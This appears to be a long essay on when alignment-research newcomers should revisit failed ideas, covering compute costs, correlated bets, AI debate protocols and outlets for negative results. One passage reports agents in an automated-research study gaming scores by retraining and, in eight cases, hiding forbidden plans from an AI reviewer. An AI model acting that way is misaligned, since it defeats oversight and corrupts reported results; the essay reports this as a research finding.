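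To estimate s, a fellow can ask what the first experiment would have shown if the idea had worked. The mentor might have tried the scoring method on a model already known to be more honest than the original. If the two models scored about the same, the failed experiment is very little evidence about the vector.

Failures in weak tests add up slowly as evidence against an idea. If each test has a 10% chance of detecting a working idea, and the tests miss it for unrelated reasons, 22 failures are about as much evidence as one failure in the strong test. The 22 failures would be even weaker evidence if all the teams had used the same faulty dataset.

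The old result may also no longer apply, for instance because models have changed. Let r be the chance that it still does. The probability that the idea works is then a weighted average of 2.4%, if the strong test still applies, and the original 20%, if it doesn't:

r × 2.4% + (1 − r) × 20%

With r at 50%, this comes to about 11%, roughly the same as after a middling test. Someone who wants to revive an idea will be tempted to choose a low r, so they should be able to say why the change matters for this particular failure. For example, the honesty vector stopped working in long conversations, so a new model would be a good reason to try again if it handles long conversations differently, but not if it is only better at mathematics.

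### What a repeat costs

The 2026 fellow reports that MATS budgeted $1,000 of computing per fellow per week, or $12,000 over the 12-week program. The fellow and a teammate asked for another $3,000. A few fellows training models with reinforcement learning spent more than $40,000 in three months. The fellow also says MATS planned to double the weekly budget to $2,000 for a later cohort.

The table uses the $12,000 figure and supposes that the new project has a 50% chance of detecting a working idea.

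| What happened before | Chance that the idea works | Chance that the new project succeeds | Computing cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tried it | 20% | 10% | $120,000 |
| A weak test failed | 18.4% | 9.2% | $131,000 |
| A middling test failed | 11.1% | 5.6% | $216,000 |
| A strong test failed, with a 50% chance that it still applies | 11.2% | 5.6% | $214,000 |
| A strong test failed and still applies | 2.4% | 1.2% | $984,000 |

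Retrying an idea that failed a weak test takes only about 9% more work per success than trying a new one. If the idea failed a strong test that still applies, retrying it takes about eight times as much work per success as trying a new one. Retrying could then be worthwhile only if success would be worth more than eight times as much as success with the fellow's other idea.

These figures hold only if the second project wouldn't miss a working idea for the same reason the first did. A fellow who reuses the old code and data may also reuse the flaw that hid the effect, so an exact copy of a weak test is less promising than the table suggests. The figures also leave out the fellow's living costs and the mentor's time, which may cost more than the computing.

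Fellows can limit the loss by starting with small tests. The 2026 fellow learned to run 32 processors for half an hour instead of two for eight hours, which uses the same amount of computing but gives results in time to change the day's plans. Spending a day on an idea that will almost certainly fail is a minor loss, although a quick test that fails is only weak evidence against the idea.

A failed project also trains the fellow. This fellow had never used a GPU, the type of processor that runs most AI models, before joining MATS. The fellow also learned to check the work of an AI coding assistant. For example, when the fellow asked the assistant for a blind comparison of two datasets, a filename often included the name of the behavior that the reviewer was supposed to guess.

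But a fellow would get most of this training from a new project too. The training makes any failed project less of a waste, but it's a reason to repeat one only if the fellow would learn more from the repeat than from a new project. That could happen if the mentor still has the earlier results for the fellow to compare against. Matching results would make the fellow more confident in their setup, and different results would give them something to investigate.

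One commenter used a similar argument against Wentworth, whose post questioned funding nearly everyone who wants to try alignment research. The commenter thought bad first ideas weren't a good reason to refuse people money, because they would probably improve faster if they could work full-time, as Wentworth had done. Wentworth replied that he had made most of his progress before his first grant. He wanted funders to pay newcomers to become better researchers, using materials designed for this, rather than rely on them improving by accident while they did research. If he is right, the results of a first project matter less than what the newcomer learns. Repeating a failed idea would then do the field little harm, but 12 weeks would be a long time to spend discovering an objection that a colleague could explain in an afternoon.

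### Many newcomers, one idea

Wentworth mainly argued that newcomers' projects are correlated bets, likely to fail together. A rough calculation shows how much this matters to a funder who hopes at least one will succeed.

Suppose a funder supports 20 projects, each testing an idea with a 20% chance of working, and the tests never miss an idea that works. If the 20 ideas are unrelated, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99%. If all 20 projects test the same idea, the chance is only 20%. If 15 projects share one idea and the other five have their own, in line with Wentworth's guess of 75%, there are six ideas and the chance is about 74%. The average number of successful projects is four in every case, but projects that share an idea succeed or fail together, which is less useful to the funder.

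How serious this is depends on what counts as the same idea. If Hubinger is right that newcomers are choosing the same broad topics, their 15 projects might be several separate bets. A later commenter, a senior researcher from another discipline, thought that experts in a young field tend to share concepts, tools and analogies, so they concentrate their effort on a small part of what they could explore. Moving newcomers from their own favorite idea to their mentors' favorite wouldn't make the bets less correlated. The commenter recommended bringing in outsiders and admitted a personal interest in the advice.

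Wentworth allowed for some repetition. He thought most people should ignore an idea that looks unlikely to work, but that one or two might pursue it so that not everyone made the same bet. The earlier calculation gives some support for keeping the number that small. If an idea has a 20% chance of working and each project has a 50% chance of detecting that it works, the first project has a 10% chance of success. A second project on the same idea raises the chance of at least one success by 5 percentage points, and a third by 2.5. A project on a new idea would have a 10% chance.

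If each project has only a 10% chance of detecting a working idea, however, the first adds 2 percentage points and the second adds 1.8. Repeating the idea is then almost as useful as trying a new one, and stopping after one or two attempts would be too early. Paying for one strong test would be even better.

### When competitors hide their dead ends

*The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition* (Akcigit and Liu, 2016) presents an economic model in which two firms repeat each other's failures because each has a reason to keep quiet about them. Both start on a risky line of research, which turns out to be either very valuable or a dead end. A safer line offers a smaller but certain prize. On each line, only the first firm to succeed gets paid. Successes are public, but neither firm can see what the other is working on or whether it has reached a dead end.

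When a firm discovers that the risky line of research is a dead end, it quietly switches to the safe one. If it announced the discovery, its competitor would switch too and compete for the safe prize. The competitor therefore keeps working on a line the first firm knows is hopeless.

The silence causes a second problem. The longer a firm hears nothing, the more it suspects that its competitor has found a dead end and moved on. If the risky line started with a probability μ₀ of being good, and the competitor makes discoveries at a rate λ, then after time t without news from either firm's research the probability has fallen to

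μ₀ / (1 + (1 − μ₀)λt)

In the 2013 working paper of the same title, Akcigit and Liu give an example loosely based on drug research, with μ₀ at 17% and the faster firm's λ at 6.5% a month. After 36 months of silence, the slower firm's estimate has fallen to about 6%, and it gives up on the risky line even if the faster firm has found nothing. Something similar may have happened to the people who reportedly held back unusual ideas because they imagined MIRI had already tried them in secret.

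In the same example, the slower firm spends an average of 9.6 months on research that its competitor already knows is a dead end, and the faster firm spends 11.4. Together, the firms produce 12 to 13% less value than they would if they shared everything. The loss is still 12% if the safe prize is worth only a dollar more than the cost of pursuing it, because even a tiny profit gives the firms a reason to hide their failures. Akcigit and Liu also show that a neutral organization could in theory fix the problem by making each firm pay the other for reporting a dead end. They don't present this as a practical scheme, and it would work only if firms could prove that they had failed.

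The secrecy in the model is more typical of competing AI companies than of fellows. Fellows may race to publish, but they rarely gain much when another fellow wastes a summer, so they probably leave failures unpublished for more ordinary reasons, such as the time it takes to write them up.

The model also treats a dead end as certain once a firm has found it, which sets s at 100% and makes every repeat a waste by assumption. In alignment research, a first test may be weak and a second team might find what the first one missed, so the 12% figure can't be applied to fellowships.

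### When everyone gives up too early

Sharing results quickly may also have a drawback. In 2010, the philosopher Kevin Zollman used a model to argue that a well-connected community can drop a good idea too soon. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) describes his work and tests how far the result extends.

In the simplest version, researchers choose between an old method that they know succeeds 50% of the time and a new one that succeeds 50.1% of the time, but they don't know whether the new one is slightly better or slightly worse. In each round, every researcher uses their preferred method 1,000 times, then revises their beliefs based on their own results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with. If everyone comes to believe the new method is worse, nobody collects more data on it, so they never correct the mistake.

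This mistake is easy to make because the new method produces on average only one extra success in 1,000 attempts, while luck alone typically moves the count by about 16 either way. If everyone sees everyone else's results, a few unlucky batches can lead the whole community to abandon the method at once. If the researchers form a ring and each hears only from two neighbors, some don't see the bad results and keep using the method, and their later results can persuade the others to return to it. The ring takes longer to agree but is more often right. Zollman found that stubborn researchers could protect a good idea in the same way, although a community that was both stubborn and poorly connected might never agree.

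Rosenstock and colleagues reran the model with many other settings, at least 10,000 times for each. With ten researchers, the ring's advantage fell below 2 percentage points when the new method succeeded 51% of the time, and disappeared by 52.5%. With 100 researchers and the original success rate of 50.1%, the fully connected community was right 99.12% of the time and the ring 100%, but the ring took an average of 1,977 rounds to agree, compared with 20 for the fully connected community. Limiting communication helped noticeably only when there were few researchers, small batches of data and very similar methods. Otherwise it mostly delayed agreement.

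The historical case for Zollman's worry is also weaker than it looked. His example of a misleading result that spread too widely was Palmer's ulcer study. Radomski and colleagues searched English-language medical articles from the decade before the study and found that researchers had already largely abandoned the bacterial explanation of ulcers. They added that a widely shared mistake reaches more people who might notice it. However, Rosenstock and colleagues mentioned two experiments with human groups that gave some support to an effect like Zollman's, so it may still occur where learning is difficult.

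Some alignment research probably meets that condition. Only a few people may be working on each idea, and a 12-week project produces little data. The difference between a method that works and one that doesn't may be much larger than in Zollman's example, but weak tests can make even a large difference hard to see. People may also give up more easily than in the model, because Zollman's researchers share their actual results, whereas a newcomer may hear only that something "didn't work."

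This doesn't make it useful to keep newcomers ignorant of past failures. In the model, researchers who missed the bad news help because they keep collecting data and sharing it with their neighbors. A fellow who unknowingly repeats a failed experiment and never publishes the result doesn't help others in this way.

Rosenstock and colleagues recommend asking for more evidence before dropping an idea, and having some researchers keep testing options that look less promising. In a related model they examined, limited communication worked better than full communication when researchers tried the apparently worse option 5% of the time, but worse when they tried it 35% of the time. A fellowship could apply this advice by having one or two fellows, about as many as Wentworth was willing to spare, retest a dropped idea after hearing everything the mentor remembers about the first attempt.

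## When has returning to a dropped idea paid off?

Some people think alignment researchers reject ideas too early. If they are right, many dropped ideas deserve a second look. A commenter on Wentworth's 2022 post about newcomers' bad ideas, moridinamael, worried that people reject ideas because they aren't guaranteed to work, when they should ask whether the ideas are guaranteed to fail. If no idea is guaranteed to work, researchers would be left with only underdeveloped ideas, each abandoned when somebody noticed one way it could go wrong. Quintin Pope shared this worry and added that people find it very hard to reason correctly about what will work even with many experiments, and nearly impossible without any.

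Wentworth accepted that this could happen in principle, but he thought people mostly misunderstood the objections. A critic who says "your plan fails in case X" usually means that it would fail in many cases like X, but people hear only that it isn't guaranteed to work. Advanced AI will bring unforeseen surprises, so a plan that fails at the first surprise will fail in practice. Suppose a plan for keeping an AI honest works only if the AI can't tell when people are testing it. A critic might mention that odd timestamps in the test files could reveal the test. Fixing the timestamps wouldn't answer the critic, because the AI could notice many other clues.

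Both could be right, since an idea that fails as a complete plan may still contribute something to a better one. Adam Shimi had made this case five months earlier in Conjecture's *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers*. He wouldn't have bet on any existing alignment proposal, but he thought research mostly advances through ideas that turn out to be partly right. Copernicus's sun-centered astronomy, for instance, at first predicted observations less well than the older system. Shimi reviewed several researchers' agendas, including Wentworth's, and gave his doubts about each and what he thought people could learn from it. He expected the researchers to change or abandon many of these agendas.

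One commenter replied that many ideas that looked like garbage were garbage, and asked whether the valuable ones had anything in common that people could have recognized at the time. The post doesn't identify any such feature. Its historical examples also come from successful sciences, so they can't show how often an unpromising idea leads anywhere. Another commenter pointed out that some problems have no solution, such as finding a general formula for fifth-degree equations using only arithmetic and roots. That commenter wanted at least a few people to try to prove that alignment is impossible, and Shimi was open to exploring such arguments.

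Failures can also look more predictable afterward than they were. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, made this point when critics said that a failed project at Redwood Research had been bound to fail. He thought anyone could tell an equally convincing story about any ambitious project that didn't work. People had advised him against many of his most successful projects, and if those had failed, the same people could have said they saw it coming. This is a good reason to distrust explanations made after a failure, but it doesn't show that advice against a project is usually wrong, because Steinhardt was recalling his successes.

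An objection that someone wrote down before the next attempt is more useful, because people can check whether it still applied.

### Using AI to align AI

Wentworth's most common example of a bad first idea was training an AI to help align AI. He thought plans that rely on one powerful AI to protect people from another were brittle. Even if researchers prepared for every failure they could think of, he expected something else to go wrong, leaving people to face one or two powerful systems out of control. Readers objected that engineers routinely build reliable computers from unreliable parts. Wentworth answered that the methods for correcting errors in stored data rest on a very well-understood theory, and that he would be much more optimistic if alignment had one like it.

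Wentworth's objection was a prediction about future systems and did not rest on a failed experiment. The field also never dropped the idea. Arb Research lists it as an active line of work in 2025, funded by most of the industry. But a newcomer who took Wentworth's advice in 2022 might well have avoided it.

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported work from the Anthropic Fellows Program on AI agents that do alignment research (*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*). They chose ten known problems, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth) and giving in to jailbreaks. For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, looking for ways to train the problem out of a small open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

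An agent began each attempt by reading a survey of earlier research, which other AI agents had prepared, and the results so far. It then proposed a method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate program tested the model on three to five public benchmarks and calculated, for each one,

(score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

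The baseline is the untrained model's score, and 1 is a perfect score. A model that improves from 60% to 70% has closed a quarter of the gap to a perfect score. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions across benchmarks, which falls to zero if any benchmark fails to improve. They couldn't copy answers from a stronger model, and Chen and colleagues disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

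The agents reduced all ten problems. For each one, their top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger, and the trained models nearly always did better in conversations where another AI tried to provoke the bad behavior.

In follow-up runs on sycophancy, however, the agents closed less than a third of the gap. The check on general abilities was also fairly loose. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases, but the test was too small to rule out chance.

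For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety had up to eight hours to devise their own methods. They produced 30 ideas covering seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking an average of 6.4 hours to do so. On three of the seven, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's general abilities.

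Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this contest was uneven. The humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the agents' winner was the best of about 150 scored attempts and probably owed some of its score to luck. In a more even comparison, Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from the human ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well.

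The agents' proposals were often very similar, much as Wentworth said newcomers' ideas are. On sycophancy, 98% of proposals followed the approach of a single earlier paper. Yet scores kept rising, and agents that explored a wider range of ideas didn't do better. Repetition probably does less harm when a test takes half an hour and everyone can see the results. The agents shared a forum where they posted the outcome of each attempt. When Chen and colleagues removed it in a test on sycophancy, the share of the gap the agents closed fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. Removing the survey of earlier research lowered the share from 29.4% to 20.7%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the differences could be due to chance.

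These results show that current AI systems can do useful alignment research when people can measure success automatically. They don't test Wentworth's main objection, which concerned much more capable systems and problems that nobody had foreseen. Chen and colleagues picked both the problems and the benchmarks in advance. They say that the results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise, and that an agent has nothing to improve if nobody has built a benchmark for the problem.

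The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents trained the same model again, hoping for a better score by chance, but eight tried to hide a forbidden plan from the AI that reviewed their proposals. None of the cheating affected the reported methods. However, the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and the reviewer was also Claude Opus 4.8, so it might share their blind spots. A more capable system that wanted to deceive its reviewer would be a much harder test.

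Another experiment came closer to the situation Wentworth had in mind, because the AI being aligned was slightly more capable than the one doing the work. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, taken before most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% on an automated alignment test, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is impressive for so little work, but the two models differed only slightly in ability, and the test covered the same ten known problems.

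The new results support Hubinger's view that ideas like this are reasonable research topics. A newcomer who avoided the whole topic because of Wentworth's warning would have missed projects that now look worthwhile. Wentworth could still be right that people shouldn't rely on one AI to protect them from a far more powerful one.

### The mistake that neither debater can find

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate, a way of using AI to supervise AI. Two AI systems argue about the answer to a question that is too hard for a person to check directly, and the person decides who won. Suppose one AI writes a large program and the other claims it contains an error. They might narrow their disagreement to a single function, and then to which version of a software library the program uses. The person can check the version without understanding the rest of the program.

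Irving and colleagues proved that debate could in theory let people judge far more complex questions than they could alone, but the proof assumed that the debaters had unlimited computing power. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, described experiments in 2020 with human debaters and judges, mostly on physics questions. They found several problems that they could fix. For instance, a dishonest debater could make a vague statement and decide later what it meant. For AI debaters, the solution was to save a copy of the debater at that point, so that the opponent could ask the copy what it had meant.

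They couldn't fix what they called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater can often build a long argument that contains a fatal mistake without either debater knowing where the mistake is. Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a huge number from cryptography. Simple tests prove that it has smaller prime factors, but nobody knows what they are. A dishonest debater could claim that it has none, and split this claim into two:

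- there is no prime factor smaller than some number X
- there is no prime factor larger than X

The honest debater knows that at least one of these statements is false, but to say reliably which one to attack, they would need to be able to factor the number. (Barnes and Christiano thought a judge could see through this particular trick. They found the physics arguments much harder to tell from honest ones.)

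Checking a few steps doesn't help much. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong, a judge who checks ten at random has a 1% chance of finding the mistake. The judge can't just side with whoever says there is a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest debater can say the same about a long, correct argument. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people could trust an argument only if it was short enough to check or robust enough to survive a few errors.

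Irving had raised a theoretical version of this problem years earlier and commented on drafts of the 2020 write-up. He later returned to it with Jonah Brown-Cohen of Google DeepMind and others, so this was a retest by people who knew exactly what had gone wrong. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the two debaters different jobs:

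1. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller ones.
2. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each smaller claim is to be true.
3. Alice picks one of Bob's estimates and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. The debate moves on to that claim, and they repeat the process until a person can judge the answer.

Alice gains only if she is right about the direction of Bob's error. Suppose she submits a program with a bug that neither can find. The original rules required Bob to find it, but now he can give each part of the program a moderate chance of working. Alice doesn't know where the bug is either, so she can't tell which of his estimates are wrong. Her guesses will be no better than coin flips, and on average she gains nothing by lying. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can make suitable estimates using an amount of computing comparable to Alice's.

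But Bob can also give low estimates to the steps of a correct argument. An honest Alice is sure to win only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't change the conclusion much. If a proof has 20 steps that must all be correct, and each independently has a 90% chance of being right, the proof has only a 12% chance of being right. By contrast, if three independent pieces of evidence are each 90% reliable and any two are enough, the chance that the claim holds is about 97%.

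In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a shorter account of their work, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) say that a stable argument exists whenever people have enough independent evidence. The proof adapts John von Neumann's method for correcting errors by majority vote. This is close to the kind of theory Wentworth said alignment lacked. The result applies only if the evidence is independent, and Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open how often people can find such evidence in practice.

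### How much of the problem did they solve?

Barnes was very impressed by the technical work on the new protocol, but she didn't think it should greatly change anyone's mind about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She pointed out that it didn't solve the examples from her original post and that it excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct.

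Jacob Pfau, another researcher, asked Barnes why she wasn't more persuaded. He suggested that most people hadn't realized obfuscation threatens only the ability to recognize true answers, and that the new result should change their minds. Barnes replied that she had always understood the problem this way. She said a judge could already avoid being fooled by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated, but she had wanted a way to pick out the honest ones.

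By her standard, the retest was a partial success. The protocol still rejects many honest arguments, but researchers now know one kind it can accept. Irving also said the protocol needs two debaters with similar knowledge and ability. If Alice is a much stronger model than Bob, she may find arguments he can't defend against, so Wentworth's worry about more capable systems still partly applies.

Even people who understood the original failure extremely well could make a mistake when they returned to it. An early version of the paper defined stability using the probability of each claim given other claims, which caused an error in the main theorem. Three of the paper's authors, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, found the error and fixed it by using the probability of each claim on its own. The July 2026 version includes the new definition.

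Nobody has yet shown that the protocol works in training. Irving thought that most experiments on debate since 2020 had been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments, so their positive results don't show that the problem has gone away. Barnes wanted experiments to use well-trained judges and to test whether debate gives the right answer with very high reliability. Many experiments only check whether it does somewhat better than another method.

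### A failure that came back

The Redwood project that Steinhardt defended is the closest example of a retest that ran into the same trouble as earlier work. It used adversarial training, in which researchers look for inputs that make a model misbehave and then train the model on them. Critics pointed out that hundreds or even thousands of machine learning researchers had spent almost a decade trying to defend models against such inputs, without much success.

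Redwood did change the conditions. It wanted a defense that would hold against any input, while earlier researchers had usually considered only small, mathematically defined changes to an input. It also used human judgment to define which inputs counted. The project led to a paper at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. Redwood then tried several simpler versions and stopped after months of disappointing progress.

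Steinhardt, who advised Redwood on this later work, thought it should have stopped after one or two months. He partly blamed the delay on the team's unfamiliarity with earlier research. They were once stuck for a few weeks on something equivalent to a standard problem. Newcomers' own accounts don't include a case of someone unknowingly repeating a known failure. This case is similar, although here the team could have read about the problem.

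Neither change reduced the old difficulty, and a defense against every possible input is harder to build than one against small changes to an input. Steinhardt still thought Redwood had chosen an interesting problem but tackled it the wrong way. He thought a faster team might have moved on to another approach that worked. If so, the project added evidence against the methods Redwood tried, but much weaker evidence against the goal.

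### Whether the old reason still applied

The researchers who returned to debate had the most useful record to work from. Barnes and Christiano had explained that the honest debater lost because that debater couldn't locate the mistake, so Brown-Cohen and Irving could look for rules that didn't require the honest debater to locate it. Barnes could also check the new protocol against her old examples and see where the problem remained.

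Newcomers who heard in 2022 that using AI to align AI was a bad idea had less explanation available to them. When one reader asked Wentworth why he thought so, another pointed to a series of his posts, but described them as rough and said many weren't very comprehensive. Anyone who relied on the bare claim could easily have missed that Wentworth was mainly worried about surprises from very powerful systems, and might have applied his warning to small experiments with existing models too.

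At Redwood, the earlier failures were public and the reason for them still applied. Reading more of the earlier work might not have changed the team's choice of problem, but it would probably have saved them the weeks they spent stuck.

These cases can't show how often returning to a dropped idea succeeds. Researchers are more likely to write about a revival that produced a new theorem than about one that failed again, and most of the researchers in these cases had far more experience than a typical fellow. A newcomer probably couldn't have designed the new debate protocol in 12 weeks. But a clearly explained failure can suggest smaller projects. For example, Pfau proposed testing debate on questions about whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another. Only the debaters would see the proof. The results would help show how often honest debaters can find stable arguments, which the theory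 leaves open.

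## How could failed work be recorded so that newcomers find it?

A newcomer could most easily check whether someone had tried an idea by searching one public database. Aaron Scher considered building something like this during MATS 4.0, an early cohort of the program. In *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, he describes a registry where researchers would submit their plans before starting. A journal linked to the registry would accept negative results, and could promise to publish a registered study whatever its results.

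Scher hoped this would speed up research by showing people what others had already investigated. It would also give anyone counting unpublished failures the complete list of projects they would need. He thought AI systems might benefit too, since automated researchers could combine thousands of small studies that no person has time to read. The AI agents that Anthropic's fellows tested in 2026 did seem to benefit from a survey of earlier research, though the survey wasn't specifically about failures.

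His list of drawbacks is longer. He wrote that a failed project provides almost no evidence if readers don't trust the people who did it. The registry would therefore need reviewers, and the best-qualified reviewers might have better uses for their time. Strict reviewers would also reject many beginners' projects, which may be the ones other beginners are most likely to repeat.

Laboratories would keep some work private, so a newcomer who found no entry for an idea couldn't conclude that nobody had tried it. If the registry left out dangerous work, a novice might notice the gaps and fill them. Scher thought this argument proved too much, because it would count against any clear overview of the field. But he didn't want registration to force anyone to publish a dangerous result, and a researcher who registered a plan and then published nothing might reveal something.

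Another alignment writer advised against sharing even failed ideas about AI, because saving other researchers' time also speeds up AI development. The writer said no system existed for sharing such ideas privately, and suggested that someone apply for a grant to build one. A private system could include more sensitive work, but newcomers without contacts would probably be the last to get access.

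Scher wasn't sure whether the registry would make people's bets more or less correlated. They might copy projects they saw there, or they might no longer all start with the same bad idea.

He concluded that the registry didn't seem like a very good idea, given its costs and chances of success. He preferred cheaper measures, such as having respected researchers argue publicly for publishing negative results, or giving people small grants to write them up. Unwritten null results fell at TESS, perhaps partly because of publicity, and this gives the first suggestion some support.

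Suppose a fellow gets a $500 grant to spend a day or two describing a failure. A 12-week project can use $12,000 of computing, so the grants would pay for themselves if one report in 24 prevented a repeat of a failed project that size. Nobody knows whether that many would, and newcomers would have to find the reports first.

### Accepting a study before anyone knows the result

Some journals already make the kind of promise Scher had in mind. In a registered report, reviewers assess a study's introduction and methods before the researchers collect or analyze their data. If the journal accepts the plan, it guarantees publication as long as the researchers follow it.

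Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested hypotheses. The data supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports.

A rough calculation shows how strange the 96% is. Suppose a typical study detects 80% of true effects and wrongly finds 5% of false ones. If a share h of hypotheses are true, the share of positive results is

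0.8h + 0.05(1 − h)

Even if every hypothesis were true, only 80% of results would be positive. The 44% in registered reports is what we'd expect if about 52% of the hypotheses were true. Ordinary papers could reach 96% honestly only if their studies were much better at detecting effects and nearly all their hypotheses were true.

Scheel and colleagues considered it plausible that registered reports reduce publication bias, false positives or both. But researchers chose which format to use, and some may have chosen registered reports for hypotheses they already doubted. *Preregistration in practice* describes two other comparisons with smaller gaps, 64% against 79% and 48% against 66%. Those comparisons also included studies whose researchers had registered a plan without a promise of publication, so the promise may matter more than the registration, although the comparisons weren't designed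 to separate their effects.

*Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers compared 29 registered reports with 57 ordinary papers on similar topics. They rated the registered reports about as novel and creative as the ordinary papers, and considerably more rigorous.

The format would be awkward for a 12-week fellowship. If reviewers took a month to approve a plan, a third of the program would be over, and many fellows change their question after a few weeks. It would suit a planned retest during a 6- or 12-month extension much better, because the earlier attempt has already settled most of the question and the fellow could agree with skeptics beforehand on what would count as success.

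### What the Alignment Journal accepts

The Alignment Journal is a new peer-reviewed journal focused on theoretical and conceptual research. When its organizers announced it in early 2026, a reader asked whether it would accept experiments based on their setup instead of their results. One organizer thought this was probably a low priority, because conceptual work seemed less vulnerable to publication bias than experimental psychology or economics, but invited evidence that alignment research had a serious problem with such bias.

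Another reader suggested registered reports for expensive computing experiments. An organizer replied that compulsory registration is cumbersome for exploratory research, and that one journal couldn't enforce it because researchers could publish elsewhere. The journal also had no plans yet to accept replications of empirical work, because its organizers wanted to start with a narrow scope. But one of them saw a strong argument for replications and was willing to leave the decision to the editorial board.

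The detailed plans that the Alignment Journal published in April didn't include replications or registered reports, which are studies accepted before their results are known. By September, its editors had adopted a more welcoming policy on failures, describing negative results as "in scope and we would like more of them". They listed impossibility theorems, counterexamples to claimed guarantees, refutations of published results, and attempts to formalize an idea that failed for a reason the researcher can explain. A failed replication might qualify as a refutation, but the policy doesn't mention replications and still doesn't offer registered reports.

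Barnes and Christiano's account of why debate broke down would probably fit this policy, but most fellows' failed experiments would not. The editors want claims that matter beyond any particular model or dataset. They reject most benchmark papers without review, along with papers on training techniques that researchers judge mainly by performance. The hypothetical mentor whose honesty vector stopped working in long conversations would need to explain why any fixed vector should fail, not just report that this one did.

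Review is also expensive. The Alignment Journal expects to pay each reviewer about $500 to $2,000, and considers an average of about $3,000 per paper reasonable. That could be worth paying for a theorem that rules out a whole approach, but it is a lot to spend on checking a fellow's two-week experiment. In return, readers get a "reviewer abstract", in which one of the reviewers describes an accepted paper's strengths, weaknesses and relation to earlier work, which could help newcomers judge how far a negative result extends. The editors planned to open submissions to everyone in October 2026.

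### Workshops for negative results

Machine learning conferences offer more room for failed experiments. NeurIPS (2026) let authors label a main-track paper "Negative Results", but warned that the bar for significance and originality was high. Few beginners will produce a failure as important as its two examples. One is a proof that an algorithm usually can't satisfy several definitions of fairness at once, and the other is a well-known paper showing that standard explanations of why neural networks generalize were inadequate.

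Smaller workshops are more realistic. ICBINB, short for "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", invited papers on the limitations of language models for a workshop in April 2026, and listed alignment among its topics. Its organizers said that sharing failures keeps teams from going down the same unproductive paths. They asked for four things:

- the problem
- a solution proposed in earlier research
- what happened when the authors tried it
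- an investigation of why it failed

Full papers could be up to four pages long. Authors could also submit a two-page "tiny paper" describing only a challenge and the negative outcome, which would suit a fellow who never found out what went wrong.

The Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP (natural language processing) meets for the seventh time in late October 2026. Its organizers particularly want reports, with some explanation, of failed techniques that many people would think reasonable to try. The common first ideas Wentworth complained about fit that description. The organizers also welcome simple methods that work suspiciously well, such as the ones the 2023 MATS team never wrote up separately.

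This year the organizers are also asking authors to name the paper that reported the original success, so that both groups can discuss the failure. The original researchers might recognize a mistake in the setup, as someone who had built a working laser could see that the lead was too long.

But fellows can easily miss these opportunities. Submissions closed on January 31 for the first workshop and June 1 for the second, so a fellow whose project failed in August 2026 was too late for both. Someone also has to pay for an author to attend. And newcomers will find the papers only if they know that such workshops exist or come across the right paper in an ordinary search.

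### Reviews and personal posts

Arb Research tries to collect scattered work in its annual Shallow Review, partly to help new researchers find their way around. The review often lists critiques next to recent work on a topic. For example, the entry on unlearning links to 18 pieces of work and to a critique that calls existing evaluations of unlearning in language models inconclusive. A newcomer can learn within a minute that the evidence is disputed, then read the critique to find out why.

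The compilers spent only about two hours on each entry and weren't specialists in most of the topics. They can point to a public disagreement but will rarely discover why a team stopped. They invite corrections in the comments and promise to add anything important they missed. A researcher who knows about a dead end could therefore get it into the review by leaving a short comment instead of writing a paper.

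Personal posts can include much smaller failures. When BorisTheBrave described his three failed projects, one reader said that failures were very common and that more people should write about them. The reader had hoped to hear about some obvious blunders, and thought "failed" was misleading because each project had code and a write-up, which is more than most failed projects get. BorisTheBrave hadn't expected anyone to read the projects so closely. The reader also offered to introduce him to possible collaborators, so an honest post can bring some professional benefit, at least when the work behind it is good.

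The reader also found that the code for one project was private. A researcher can check for this by opening the links while logged out. Scher made his own post easier to find by starting it with a line of search terms, including "negative results" and "null results".

### A closing report from every fellow

No alignment program seems to require fellows to file a closing report on a project that failed. A poster usually presents what a fellow found, not the approaches that failed. A program could ask each fellow to write one page about those approaches in the final week. If this took half a day, a cohort of 120 would spend 60 working days in total. Research managers, who already follow each project, could check that the reports were clear.

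Fellows might hide their mistakes if the report could affect their chances of an extension. The program could reduce this risk by collecting reports after it had made those decisions, and by letting fellows publish anonymously. Here is how closing reports compare with the other options:

| Option | What it would record | Who pays | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher's registry | Planned experiments, whatever their results | Nobody yet | Too few researchers take part |
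| Alignment Journal | Failures with a theoretical lesson | Philanthropic funds | Most failed experiments don't qualify |
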